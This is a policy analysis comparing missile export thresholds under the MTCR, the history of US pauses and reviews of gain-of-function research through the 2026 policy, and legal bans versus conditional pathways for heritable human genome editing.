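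One of the best-known examples of the competition argument supports it less well. Karako writes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions. But Turkey is also a member of the regime. It could sell the Bayraktar TB2 without facing the presumption of denial because the drone carries only about 150 kg, and an American company could have offered a drone of that size on the same terms. In 2025, Reuters reported another reason Washington was not giving Ukraine large drones, its fear that Russia would capture the technology.

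### South Korea's moving limit

The MTCR does not restrict the missiles a country develops for itself, but South Korea accepted a separate threshold on those it developed. In 1979 it agreed to build no ballistic missile with a range above 180 km or a payload above 500 kg, in return for US help with its missile programme. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, explains that Washington wanted to block South Korea's ambition to build nuclear weapons.

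| Year | Limit on South Korean ballistic missiles |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg |
| 1997 or 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or up to 550 km with 1,000 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km with any payload |
| 2021 | None |

The guidelines were secret, which may be why accounts of the second step differ. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) dates it to 1997, while Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* gives 2001. In return for the longer range, the United States insisted on a right to inspect missile factories and on information before each stage of research, development and production, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. Once the 300 km limit was in place, the United States supported South Korea's admission to the MTCR.

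In 2012 Seoul reportedly asked for a range of 1,000 km, and it settled on 800 km with Washington. A missile with that range could reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). In 1983 American officials had also derived the 300 km threshold from the peninsula's geography, but they were looking for the shortest range that would interest military planners. By 2012 South Korean planners wanted to hit any target in the North from a safe distance.

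The two governments also revised the guidelines in 2020 to allow solid-fuelled space rockets. If the second step came in 2001, the intervals between changes were 22, 11, 5, 3 and 1 years. These shrinking intervals fit Schelling's warning that each exception makes the next easier to excuse, but they fit equally well with a growing threat from North Korea, whose sixth nuclear test in 2017 prompted the removal of the payload limit.

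The bargain may still have achieved its purpose. South Korea has not built a nuclear weapon, although its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American promise to defend it are also good explanations. Many American officials have since reversed their view of how missiles affect nuclear proliferation. They now hope that an ally with powerful conventional missiles will feel less need for nuclear weapons.

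### Did the regime stop missile programmes?

Even Karako, who wants the United States to replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, thinks the rule did "tremendous good". He credits the regime with raising the cost of missile programmes, slowing them and helping to reverse a few, citing Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Another commonly cited success is the end of the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement and gave up in the early 1990s under American pressure.

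The regime's effect on these programmes is difficult to separate from that of other events. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and had to admit United Nations inspectors, while South Africa was dismantling its nuclear bombs and ending apartheid. A firm estimate would require comparing programmes that could buy parts from members with similar ones that could not, but missile programmes are too few and too different to do this well.

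Libya offers clearer evidence that the numbers themselves were useful. Karako recalls in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that when Libya gave up its weapons programmes, the MTCR threshold was the basis for a 2004 agreement on which missiles it could keep. The numbers were arbitrary, but after 17 years of use by governments they had become a focal point, so nobody had to invent a new standard.

Denying exports did not stop determined governments from building missiles. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states have missiles of considerable range to carry their bombs. Iran also has substantial missiles. The regime could at most delay such governments. That delay could still matter a great deal if a government changed its mind or lost power in the meantime, as happened in South Africa.

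### What defenders and reformers want

Defenders of the thresholds worry most that other countries will copy the United States. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former senior State Department official, argues that if the United States uses its national discretion to supply friends, it will struggle to stop Russia or others from doing the same for theirs. He adds that treating space rockets differently from missiles weakens the case against launch programmes in Iran and North Korea. He also expects American companies to eventually lose business to the foreign industries they help to build.

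In 2018 Van Diepen warned that an exception for drones could legitimise a later one for conventionally armed missiles. In 2025 the United States loosened its policy on Category I missiles too, although only for selected partners and without a decision by the regime. It is less clear that other members have done the same. Russia's purchases of Iranian and North Korean weapons are not evidence that they have, because the guidelines govern only members' exports.

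Reformers say that American officials had turned the presumption of denial into a prohibition. Wilson and Swope (2025) write in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that Washington refused exports to close allies that had no programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and that both friends and rivals were less strict. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, two former officials of Biden's National Security Council, write in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* that companies stopped applying for licences because they expected to be refused. In 2024 the United States relaxed its arms-trade rules for its close allies Britain and Australia, but kept the old rules for nearly everything the MTCR covers.

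The reformers have the better case on slow drones, which are poorly suited to delivering a nuclear bomb and easy to buy elsewhere. Their case is weaker for ballistic missiles and space rockets, because a rocket that can carry 500 kg for 300 km can still deliver a simple nuclear weapon, whatever its buyer wants it for today. Exporting one to an ally may be sensible if the exporter trusts the ally, but the threshold was designed so that governments would not have to rely on such judgements.

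### Would a complete export ban have done better?

Members would probably have refused to ban all missile exports. The United States supplied Britain with submarine missiles, European countries developed rockets together, and some founding members were reluctant to give up sales. A ban would have removed the incentive to build missiles with a range of 290 km, just under the threshold. But governments would still have had to decide whether a large drone was a missile or an aircraft, and countries outside the regime would have had even more customers.

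American practice before the reforms came close to a ban for many buyers, so it gives some idea of what a ban would do. South Korea could not get space-launch technology from the United States and turned to Russia. The strict policy therefore reduced Washington's influence over an ally's rocket programme without stopping it. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States did export Category I drones to France, Italy, Germany and Britain.

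The regime also completely bans the export of factories for Category I systems, which Van Diepen calls its only absolute rule. The reason for the ban is that a country that buys a factory, rather than a single missile, can become a supplier itself. The American drone policy of 2020 ended the presumption of denial for slow drones but left this ban in place.

The factory ban may now be eroding because of how it is defined. Biden's memorandum excludes only "complete production facilities" with everything needed to make a Category I system independently, whereas the guidelines do not include the word "complete". The United States Studies Centre reads this as appearing to narrow the ban, while Van Diepen thinks the memorandum reaffirmed it. On the narrower reading, the United States could perhaps help an ally build a plant that makes most, but not all, of a missile. Karako wants the United States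 to go further and help Japan and Australia produce Tomahawks. The ban may have lasted longer partly because fewer customers wanted factories than drones, and it faces more pressure now that Washington wants its allies to manufacture weapons.

A complete ban on a class of missiles has also failed. In the year the MTCR began, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 km.

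## What happened when a pause on gain-of-function research became a review process?

Some gain-of-function research in the United States has paused three times since 2012. A review process replaced each of the first two pauses, and each time another pause followed. The third began in May 2025, and the policy written to end it combines a ban with a review. This history is the best available test of whether a review that replaces a pause can last.

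### Disputed benefits, disputed risks

Much gain-of-function research is uncontroversial, and the dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly to people.

For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on this work and interviewed eight experts. Seven said it had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly over whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Their disagreement was partly about what to count. Some writers credit any finding that later informs a vaccine, while others count only research that developers used directly.

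Nearly everyone GAO consulted accepted that gain-of-function research carries risks of accident and misuse, but none of the literature identified an illness or outbreak that definitely came from it. Experts disagreed about Covid-19. One said that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural origin was also plausible. The government has therefore had to regulate this research without an agreed example of the harm.

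### Two halts and two reviews

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The following January about 40 influenza researchers from several countries agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government published new rules in February 2013, the month after the halt ended. The rules included a special review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) of proposals for this kind of H5N1 research.

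That arrangement lasted 20 months. In the summer of 2014, staff at one federal agency accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers at a second agency found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither lapse involved gain-of-function research, but both raised doubts about laboratory safety. That October the government paused funding for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments.

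The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, found 21 projects that contained such experiments, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The New York Times reported in December 2017 that NIH had made exceptions for ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS. Only about half of the affected projects therefore stayed paused for the full period.

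A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. In December 2017, HHS adopted a review framework consistent with that conclusion, and NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted three years and two months. The new policy met the condition for ending the pause, although scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the research was.

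### Three proposals in five years

Under the 2017 framework, an agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, a panel from across HHS assessed it against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The panel made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

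By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had stopped, and the panel approved both in 2018. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH instead funded a revised version that did not involve enhanced pandemic pathogens.

The number may be so small because little research was dangerous enough to qualify, because scientists avoided proposing it, or because agencies were not referring everything they should. GAO couldn't rule out the last explanation, since HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated" and officials could interpret it differently. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it.

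The definition was also narrow. It covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and the framework excluded natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine production. When the framework appeared, Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity specialists, thought its principles were reasonable but said the review process could be stronger.

GAO asked HHS to define the phrase and to tell the public more about who reviewed proposals and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025.

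### A replacement that never took effect

Covid-19 exposed a weakness in the 2017 definition. The virus kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so easily that it caused a global disaster. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisers proposed extending reviews to pathogens without a high fatality rate.

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. It merged two systems, one for research that others could misuse and one for research on pandemic pathogens. The University of Georgia summarised its categories for researchers:

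- Category 1 covered work with any of more than 80 listed agents and toxins that was reasonably anticipated to produce one of nine outcomes.
- Category 2 covered work on a pathogen with pandemic potential, or work expected to create one, that was reasonably anticipated to produce one of a separate set of outcomes. Research that met both definitions went into Category 2.

Universities would oversee Category 1 work with the agency that funded it. Category 2 work would also need a review by the relevant federal department. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He called it clearer than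 the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the research.

The 2024 policy also supplied the missing definition of "reasonably anticipated". In the text reproduced by the University of Illinois, an outcome meets this standard if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This helps, but the definition doesn't set a numerical threshold. If experts put the chance of a dangerous result at 5 percent, a university that takes "non-trivial" to mean at least 1 percent would report the project, while one that takes it to mean at least 10 percent would not.

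Universities never had to apply the definition, because President Trump ordered the policy's replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect.

### The halt of 2025

Executive Order 14292 gave officials 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to write a new policy and told them to arrange the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work on 7 May. On 18 June it announced that it would end support for projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the other projects at least until the new policy was in operation, according to the notice quoted by the University of Maine.

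The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), reports that the suspension covered 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2014 pause had named three viruses, whereas the 2025 order covered any infectious agent or toxin that research might make more harmful.

While officials worked on the replacement, continuing research stayed under the older policies that the 2024 policy was supposed to replace, as Kuiken (2025) pointed out in a report for Congress. The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after its deadline, and released it on 28 July.

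Projects remained suspended after the release. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires them to wait until agencies have issued guidance and set up a review panel. The policy allows 90 days for the panel. It gives 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused.

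### What the 2026 policy bans

The new policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts. The research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and it must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life);
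2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

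| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes | Possible after a single independent panel has reviewed it |
| Research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other foreign research that could pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency has assessed the threat and the institution's oversight |

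The boundary between the first two categories depends on how likely the outcome is. The U.S. Government policy defines "has the potential" in nearly the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Researchers therefore have some guidance on when they need a review, but almost none on when a review cannot lead to approval.

The policy is also unclear about what the panel may approve. The table of categories lists potential dangerous research as permissible after review. But every such project needs a safety plan, and the definitions say this plan "is not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. On the stricter reading, the panel could approve a project only after the researchers had changed it enough that it no longer belonged in the category.

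The penalties make these questions important. A researcher whose work unexpectedly enters the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise the change can face a funding ban of up to five years, the same maximum as for a deliberately false declaration. An agency may also hold the employer responsible. The panel may check up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work falls outside the policy.

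For AI, the policy separates design from construction. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make an agent that would meet either definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. A practical reason for drawing the line at construction is that physical work is easier to notice than computation. But the policy counts hazardous information among the harms it aims to prevent, and a finished design could be hazardous before anyone built it.

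### One project under three definitions

A list of pathogens is the easiest rule to apply, because a researcher can look up the name. It can't include undiscovered pathogens, and adding new ones can cause problems. HHS officials told GAO that listing the Covid virus as a controlled agent would have burdened clinics with inspections and reports during the pandemic. The 2017 framework relied on a judgement of how dangerous the result of the research would be, and the 2024 policy combined a list with such a judgement. The 2026 policy describes itself as a move away from lists, and its seven outcomes apply to any microorganism that can harm people, animals, plants or materials.

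A hypothetical project shows the difference. A university asks for federal money to find out whether a livestock virus could adapt to people, which would mean making a version that infects them. The virus isn't on any government list. Experts think the new version might well spread widely if it escaped. They expect it would cause moderate illness and few deaths, but enough cases to overwhelm hospitals.

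| Rule | Status of the project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 framework | No special review | The new virus would not be highly virulent |
| 2024 policy | Review by the university and the federal department; may go ahead | Category 2 covers pathogens that spread widely and cause moderate disease |
| 2026 policy | Prohibited | The project seeks to change the host range, and a surge in hospital admissions counts as a significant consequence |

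If the university changed its plan so that it had a small but real chance of producing a virus able to infect people, the project would probably move to the 2026 policy's review category. If experts expected the new virus to cause only mild colds, the project might fall outside the policy, even though it changed the host range in the same way. Many ordinary experiments produce one of the seven listed outcomes, so the list alone doesn't identify banned work. The distinction depends on a forecast of the consequences, much as it did in 2017.

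### Supporters and critics

The government says the policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard". In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and stresses its independent reviews. Supporters argue that some experiments carry risks that no benefit could justify, so the government should not judge them case by case.

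The policy corrects several faults that GAO found in the 2017 framework. One panel serves the whole government, its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it has to report publicly every year. It can also check work that an agency did not refer. But the government could have made all these improvements to the review without a ban.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties are high, and its line between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous. It expects the policy to stop work that the country needs for future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

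Even people who want tighter rules are unsure about the new U.S. policy. Lipsitch had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A year later he said that the policy could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks that its purpose is to discourage all infectious-disease research. Both spoke to Reardon for *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

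The critics' worry that the policy will deter legitimate research is plausible. A researcher who wrongly decides that a project is harmless could lose five years of funding, whereas one who drops a useful project loses only that project. Cautious universities will therefore probably avoid some work that is clearly permitted. The tuberculosis projects suggest that officials can also interpret a broad definition broadly. Supporters could answer that the suspension was a temporary precaution and that the new panel exists to release such projects. Nobody can judge whether the panel will do this until it has made some decisions.

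### Why the reviews did not last

The 2017 review framework operated for more than seven years, longer than all three halts combined. In that sense, review has been the most stable arrangement so far. But the first review process lasted less than two years, and the 2024 version ended before it was due to take effect.

No reviewed project is known to have caused harm that discredited the process. A pause replaced the first review after accidents in unrelated laboratories. The second review lost support after a pandemic whose origin is still disputed, amid concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. A new president then replaced it. A review body is vulnerable to such events because it has approved dangerous-sounding work and has to defend those approvals. The 2017 panel was poorly placed to defend its approvals because HHS told the public so little about its decisions.

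The halts were hard to sustain for a different reason: they stopped research people wanted. NIH exempted ten of 21 projects from the 2014 pause. The 2026 policy is meant to make the prohibition permanent, but it includes a review category, an expedited procedure for emergencies and a footnote about medical benefits. If officials interpret "substantial risk" narrowly, most disputed projects will go to the panel, and the ban will work much like a strict review.

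All of these government measures were executive policies, which a president can replace without Congress. The American record is therefore better evidence of how easily presidents can change funding policy than of whether review is unstable in itself. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the full Senate's calendar that September, would create a review board by law, so a future president would need Congress to abolish it. Another Senate bill from 2025 would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research.

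### Research that federal money does not reach

The voluntary halt of 2012 applied to researchers in several countries, whoever funded them, but nobody could enforce it. The US government could enforce its later measures only through federal funding. In 2014 officials could ask privately funded scientists to join the pause but could not require it. The 2017 framework covered only research funded by HHS, though the advisory board that inspired it had recommended oversight of all such research in the United States, regardless of who funded it.

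The 2026 policy reaches further by using grants as leverage over whole institutions. A university that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including work that a company or foundation pays for, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year. The ban still applies only to federal funds. A company that takes no federal money is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. Refusing could count against it if it later applied for a grant or contract, but this is a weak threat to a company that never intends to apply.

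The policy can stop American money from supporting research in a country of concern, but that country's government can pay for the work itself. NIH can require progress reports and add safety terms while it funds a project, but it loses that power when it ends the grant. Missile exporters face the same problem when a buyer they have refused turns to a less demanding seller. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) found that almost all the G20 members it examined had public guidance similar to America's, but that documentation varied widely, including for high-risk agents such as Ebola. Work that moves abroad could therefore end up under rules as strict as the American ones or much weaker.

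### How anyone would know that risk had fallen

The absence of a pandemic would be almost no evidence that the pause worked. Suppose each of the 11 projects that received no exemption in 2014 had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, an invented figure that would be frightening for a single laboratory. Even without the pause, the chance that any of them would start a pandemic over three years would have been only about 0.3 percent.

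Data on smaller, more frequent events would be more useful. If laboratories reported every accidental exposure and equipment failure, analysts could compare the rates for reviewed and unreviewed projects. They would also have to measure how much work each laboratory did, because a pause lowers the number of accidents simply by reducing activity.

The best evidence that a review works would be a record of how it changed projects. The third proposal under the 2017 framework is the only known example of a reviewed study that went ahead without its dangerous element. If the new panel reports many such cases, and the revised studies still answer their original questions, the review will have reduced risk with little harm to science. A panel that approves nearly everything unchanged would be harder to defend, unless researchers had already made their proposals safer because they expected a review.

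The main question about a ban is whether the work stopped or moved. Investigators could follow the 21 projects from 2014 and the 40 from 2025 to find out whether the scientists changed methods, found private money or joined laboratories abroad. The 2026 policy requires universities to report privately funded work to the government, which will provide some of this information. But agencies may treat those reports as confidential business information, so outside researchers may not see them.

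## Have legal prohibitions on heritable genome editing held better than conditional pathways?

Heritable genome editing has had a prohibition and a conditional pathway at the same time, whereas American policy on dangerous virus research alternated between halts and reviews. Dozens of countries forbid heritable editing, and since 2015 scientific academies have published conditions under which it might one day be justified. The only three children known to have been born from edited embryos came from one experiment in China, which broke Chinese rules and did not meet the academies' conditions.

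People disagree about which kind of rule better prevents premature use. Supporters of a flat ban think published conditions encourage ambitious scientists to decide for themselves that they have met them. Supporters of a pathway think a high public standard gives scientists a reason to wait, whereas a ban with no route to approval drives them to work in secret or abroad. The comparison is uneven because the bans are mostly law, while the pathways are only advice that no government has adopted for heritable editing.

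### What the bans cover

Doctors already edit the body cells of patients. In 2023, the US drug regulator approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Those changes affect only the patient, whereas heritable editing also affects descendants.

Laboratories also edit embryos that nobody intends to implant. In 2026 Kathy Niakan's group at the University of Cambridge disabled the NANOG gene in donated embryos to learn the gene's function, and let the embryos develop for at most six and a half days. Britain's fertility regulator licensed the work, but implanting one of the embryos would have been illegal in both Britain and Australia, according to Monash University's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development*.

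Most bans apply at implantation. This line is clear, but it lets scientists legally develop nearly all the techniques needed for heritable editing.

### The prohibitions

The Council of Europe's ban on altering the genome of descendants, Article 13 of the 1997 Oviedo Convention, binds about 30 states. Britain and Germany never signed the convention, though both have their own laws. The Council's bioethics committee re-examined the article after CRISPR appeared and decided not to propose changing it.

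Japan has the newest national ban. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports that parliament passed it in July. Scientists there may still edit embryos for basic research, but they must send the government a plan and wait 60 days before starting.

| Country | Year of law | What it forbids | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1990 | Altering the DNA of human reproductive cells | 5 years |
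| Australia | 2002 | Altering a human cell so that descendants inherit the change | 15 years |
| Canada | 2004 | Altering a cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change | 10 years |
| United Kingdom | 2008 | Implanting an embryo with altered DNA, with one exception added in 2015 | 10 years |
| China | 2021 | Implanting an edited embryo, in serious cases | 7 years |
| Japan | 2026 | Implanting an edited embryo | 10 years |

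The United States has no such criminal law. Anyone testing a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly budget has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge any application involving a heritable change to an embryo. The law treats the application as never received, so the trial cannot legally begin. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Some observers told NPR (2025) that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment might lead to a change.

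In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues published the fullest survey of national policies. They examined 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of those had possible exceptions. None explicitly permitted it. Far fewer had a policy on laboratory editing; 23 prohibited it and 11 permitted it.

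These counts include guidelines as well as laws, so they overstate how many countries could punish violators. When The Guardian (2026) wrote that 70 countries have laws against the practice, it may have used the survey's figure for prohibitions without exceptions. But the main finding, that no country explicitly permits the practice, still stands, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reported the same in November 2026.

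The New Atlantis' *Take No for an Answer on Genetic Engineering* argues that these bans already amount to a political consensus, which scientists and ethicists ignored while they kept debating ideal conditions. That criticism is fair for Europe, where several parliaments debated their laws at length, but less so for the United States, where Congress passed the FDA clause as part of a very large spending bill.

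### The published routes to permission

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, who included scientists from the American, British and Chinese academies, declared that clinical use of heritable genome editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

A committee of the US National Academies went further in February 2017. It wrote that trials needed caution, but that "caution does not mean they must be prohibited". It listed ten criteria, including:

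- no reasonable alternative;
- a serious disease, and a gene convincingly shown to cause it or to make it much more likely;
- an edit that changes the gene to a version already common in healthy people;
- credible evidence on risks and benefits;
- openness, and plans to follow the family over several generations.

The committee asked for continuing public participation but no longer made social consensus a condition for the first trial. This made the pathway easier to use, because regulators can check laboratory data but have no agreed way to measure consensus.

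In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, called heritable editing morally permissible in some circumstances. The council wanted the fertility regulator to decide case by case if Parliament ever changed the law, which it has not done. One campaign group accused the council of opening the door to unrestricted genetic engineering, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *'Morally permissible': Genetically altered babies get nod from UK ethics panel* (2018).

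In 2020 an international commission set up by the American academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed a staged route to heritable genome editing. Nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could edit embryos precisely and reliably, which they could not yet do. The first uses should then be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with no other chance, or a very poor one, of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them. An international panel would assess the evidence before any country moved to a wider class of uses.

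That first class is tiny because clinics can already test embryos. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of being unaffected. With four embryos, the chance that all are affected is 0.25^4, or about 0.4 percent. Editing would add to what testing offers mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis.

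The commission set narrower conditions than the 2017 criteria, although critics had feared that each new report would loosen them. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee published reports on how countries could oversee all human genome editing. It recommended a registry of trials and a way to report suspected misconduct, but it set no scientific test for a first use.

### A licensed exception in Britain

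Britain licenses one procedure that makes a heritable change, called mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, have 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg with faulty mitochondria into a donor's egg with healthy ones. The procedure doesn't edit any genes, but a girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her children.

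Parliament legalised the procedure in 2015. The regulator has to license each clinic and approve each patient. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and had approved 35 patients by July 2025, when the Newcastle team reported eight babies born to seven women. The faulty mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable in the babies or at levels very unlikely to cause disease, and doctors are following the children's development.

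The first well-known birth after this kind of procedure came before any of these, and the procedure was unlicensed. In 2016 John Zhang, who ran a New York fertility clinic, announced the birth of a boy from an embryo his team had created in New York and implanted in Mexico. The FDA later told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. The budget clause covers this procedure too, so he could not have obtained American permission however good his evidence was.

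This is the best evidence for a conditional pathway. The American ban did not stop an American clinic from going ahead, while British doctors waited for permission and then published their results. Parliament's exception has also stayed narrow for more than ten years, and editing an embryo's genes for reproduction is still illegal. But Britain had a single regulator with power over every fertility clinic, which few countries have. British licensing also could not control clinics abroad, and some in Ukraine and Greece have offered the procedure for infertility, where its benefit is much less certain.

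### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third child followed in 2019. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not, but clinics can prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm.

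China's 2003 health ministry norms already forbade fertility clinics from using gene-altered embryos for reproduction. The norms were not criminal law, and the related regulations capped fines at 30,000 yuan, a little over $4,000. He Jiankui got around the rules with a forged ethics approval and by having other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, who had HIV and so could not get fertility treatment.

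He Jiankui also cited the 2017 report of the US National Academies in support of his work. Supporters of flat bans see this as proof of their argument, because he presented its list of strict conditions as approval. This does show that such a list can be misused, but it is weaker evidence that the report caused the experiment. He said he had practised on animal and human embryos for several years, so he had probably started before the report was published in February 2017.

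The experiment clearly failed the 2017 criteria, because there was a reasonable alternative, the edits created new versions of the gene instead of a common healthy one, and He Jiankui worked in secret. Defenders of conditional pathways can therefore say that the standard was sound and that critics could show at once how he had broken it. But nobody was responsible for applying the criteria before the embryos were implanted. A scientist willing to forge an approval might have deceived a proper review body too, although a regulator that asked for laboratory data would have been harder to fool than a hospital committee.

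China's prohibition failed, but it was weak, with a fine smaller than the cost of the experiment. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and convicted two colleagues. China's criminal ban followed in March 2021. In 2024 its science ministry called all clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted", as Genetic Literacy Project's *'Irresponsible': China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024) reports. No edited birth in China has come to light since 2019, which helps the case for bans with real penalties. The prison sentence seems to have done little to change He's mind. Since his release he has gone "from repentant to defiant" and promised to resume work on edited babies, according to Stein (2025).

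Several American scientists had heard about the plan beforehand, and none made it public. Neither a ban nor a pathway helps much if the people who see a violation coming don't know whom to tell. The 2020 commission and the WHO committee both asked for a reporting system.

It is still unknown whether the edits harmed the three children. He Jiankui told Zimmer (2026) in January that they were "healthy, beautiful babies", but nobody independent has examined them. There is also no proof that the edits protect them from HIV.

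### The moratorium that nobody adopted

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two inventors of CRISPR methods, called for governments to forbid all clinical use of heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Under their proposal, each country could then follow a conditional pathway, allowing a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and judged that its society broadly agreed.

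The presidents of the two American academies and the Royal Society replied in the same journal. They agreed that no one should go ahead without broad social consensus, but they did not endorse a moratorium and pointed to the commission they were setting up. The commission's report the following year described how a first use could happen. People who had wanted governments to decide first whether to allow heritable editing thought the report answered the wrong question.

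The five years would have ended in March 2024. No formal moratorium existed during that time, yet the only known birth of a gene-edited child was He's third, from a pregnancy that began before the call appeared. A binding halt might have reassured the public, but no evidence suggests it would have prevented any births.

### South Africa's guidelines

South Africa provides the strongest recent evidence that setting conditions for heritable editing can be read as permitting it. Its 2024 health research guidelines included a section on ethical and scientific requirements for heritable editing. Critics read it as making South Africa the first country to allow edited babies. The ethics council responsible for the guidelines says that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act authorise heritable editing as therapy. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists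 and patient advocates objected.

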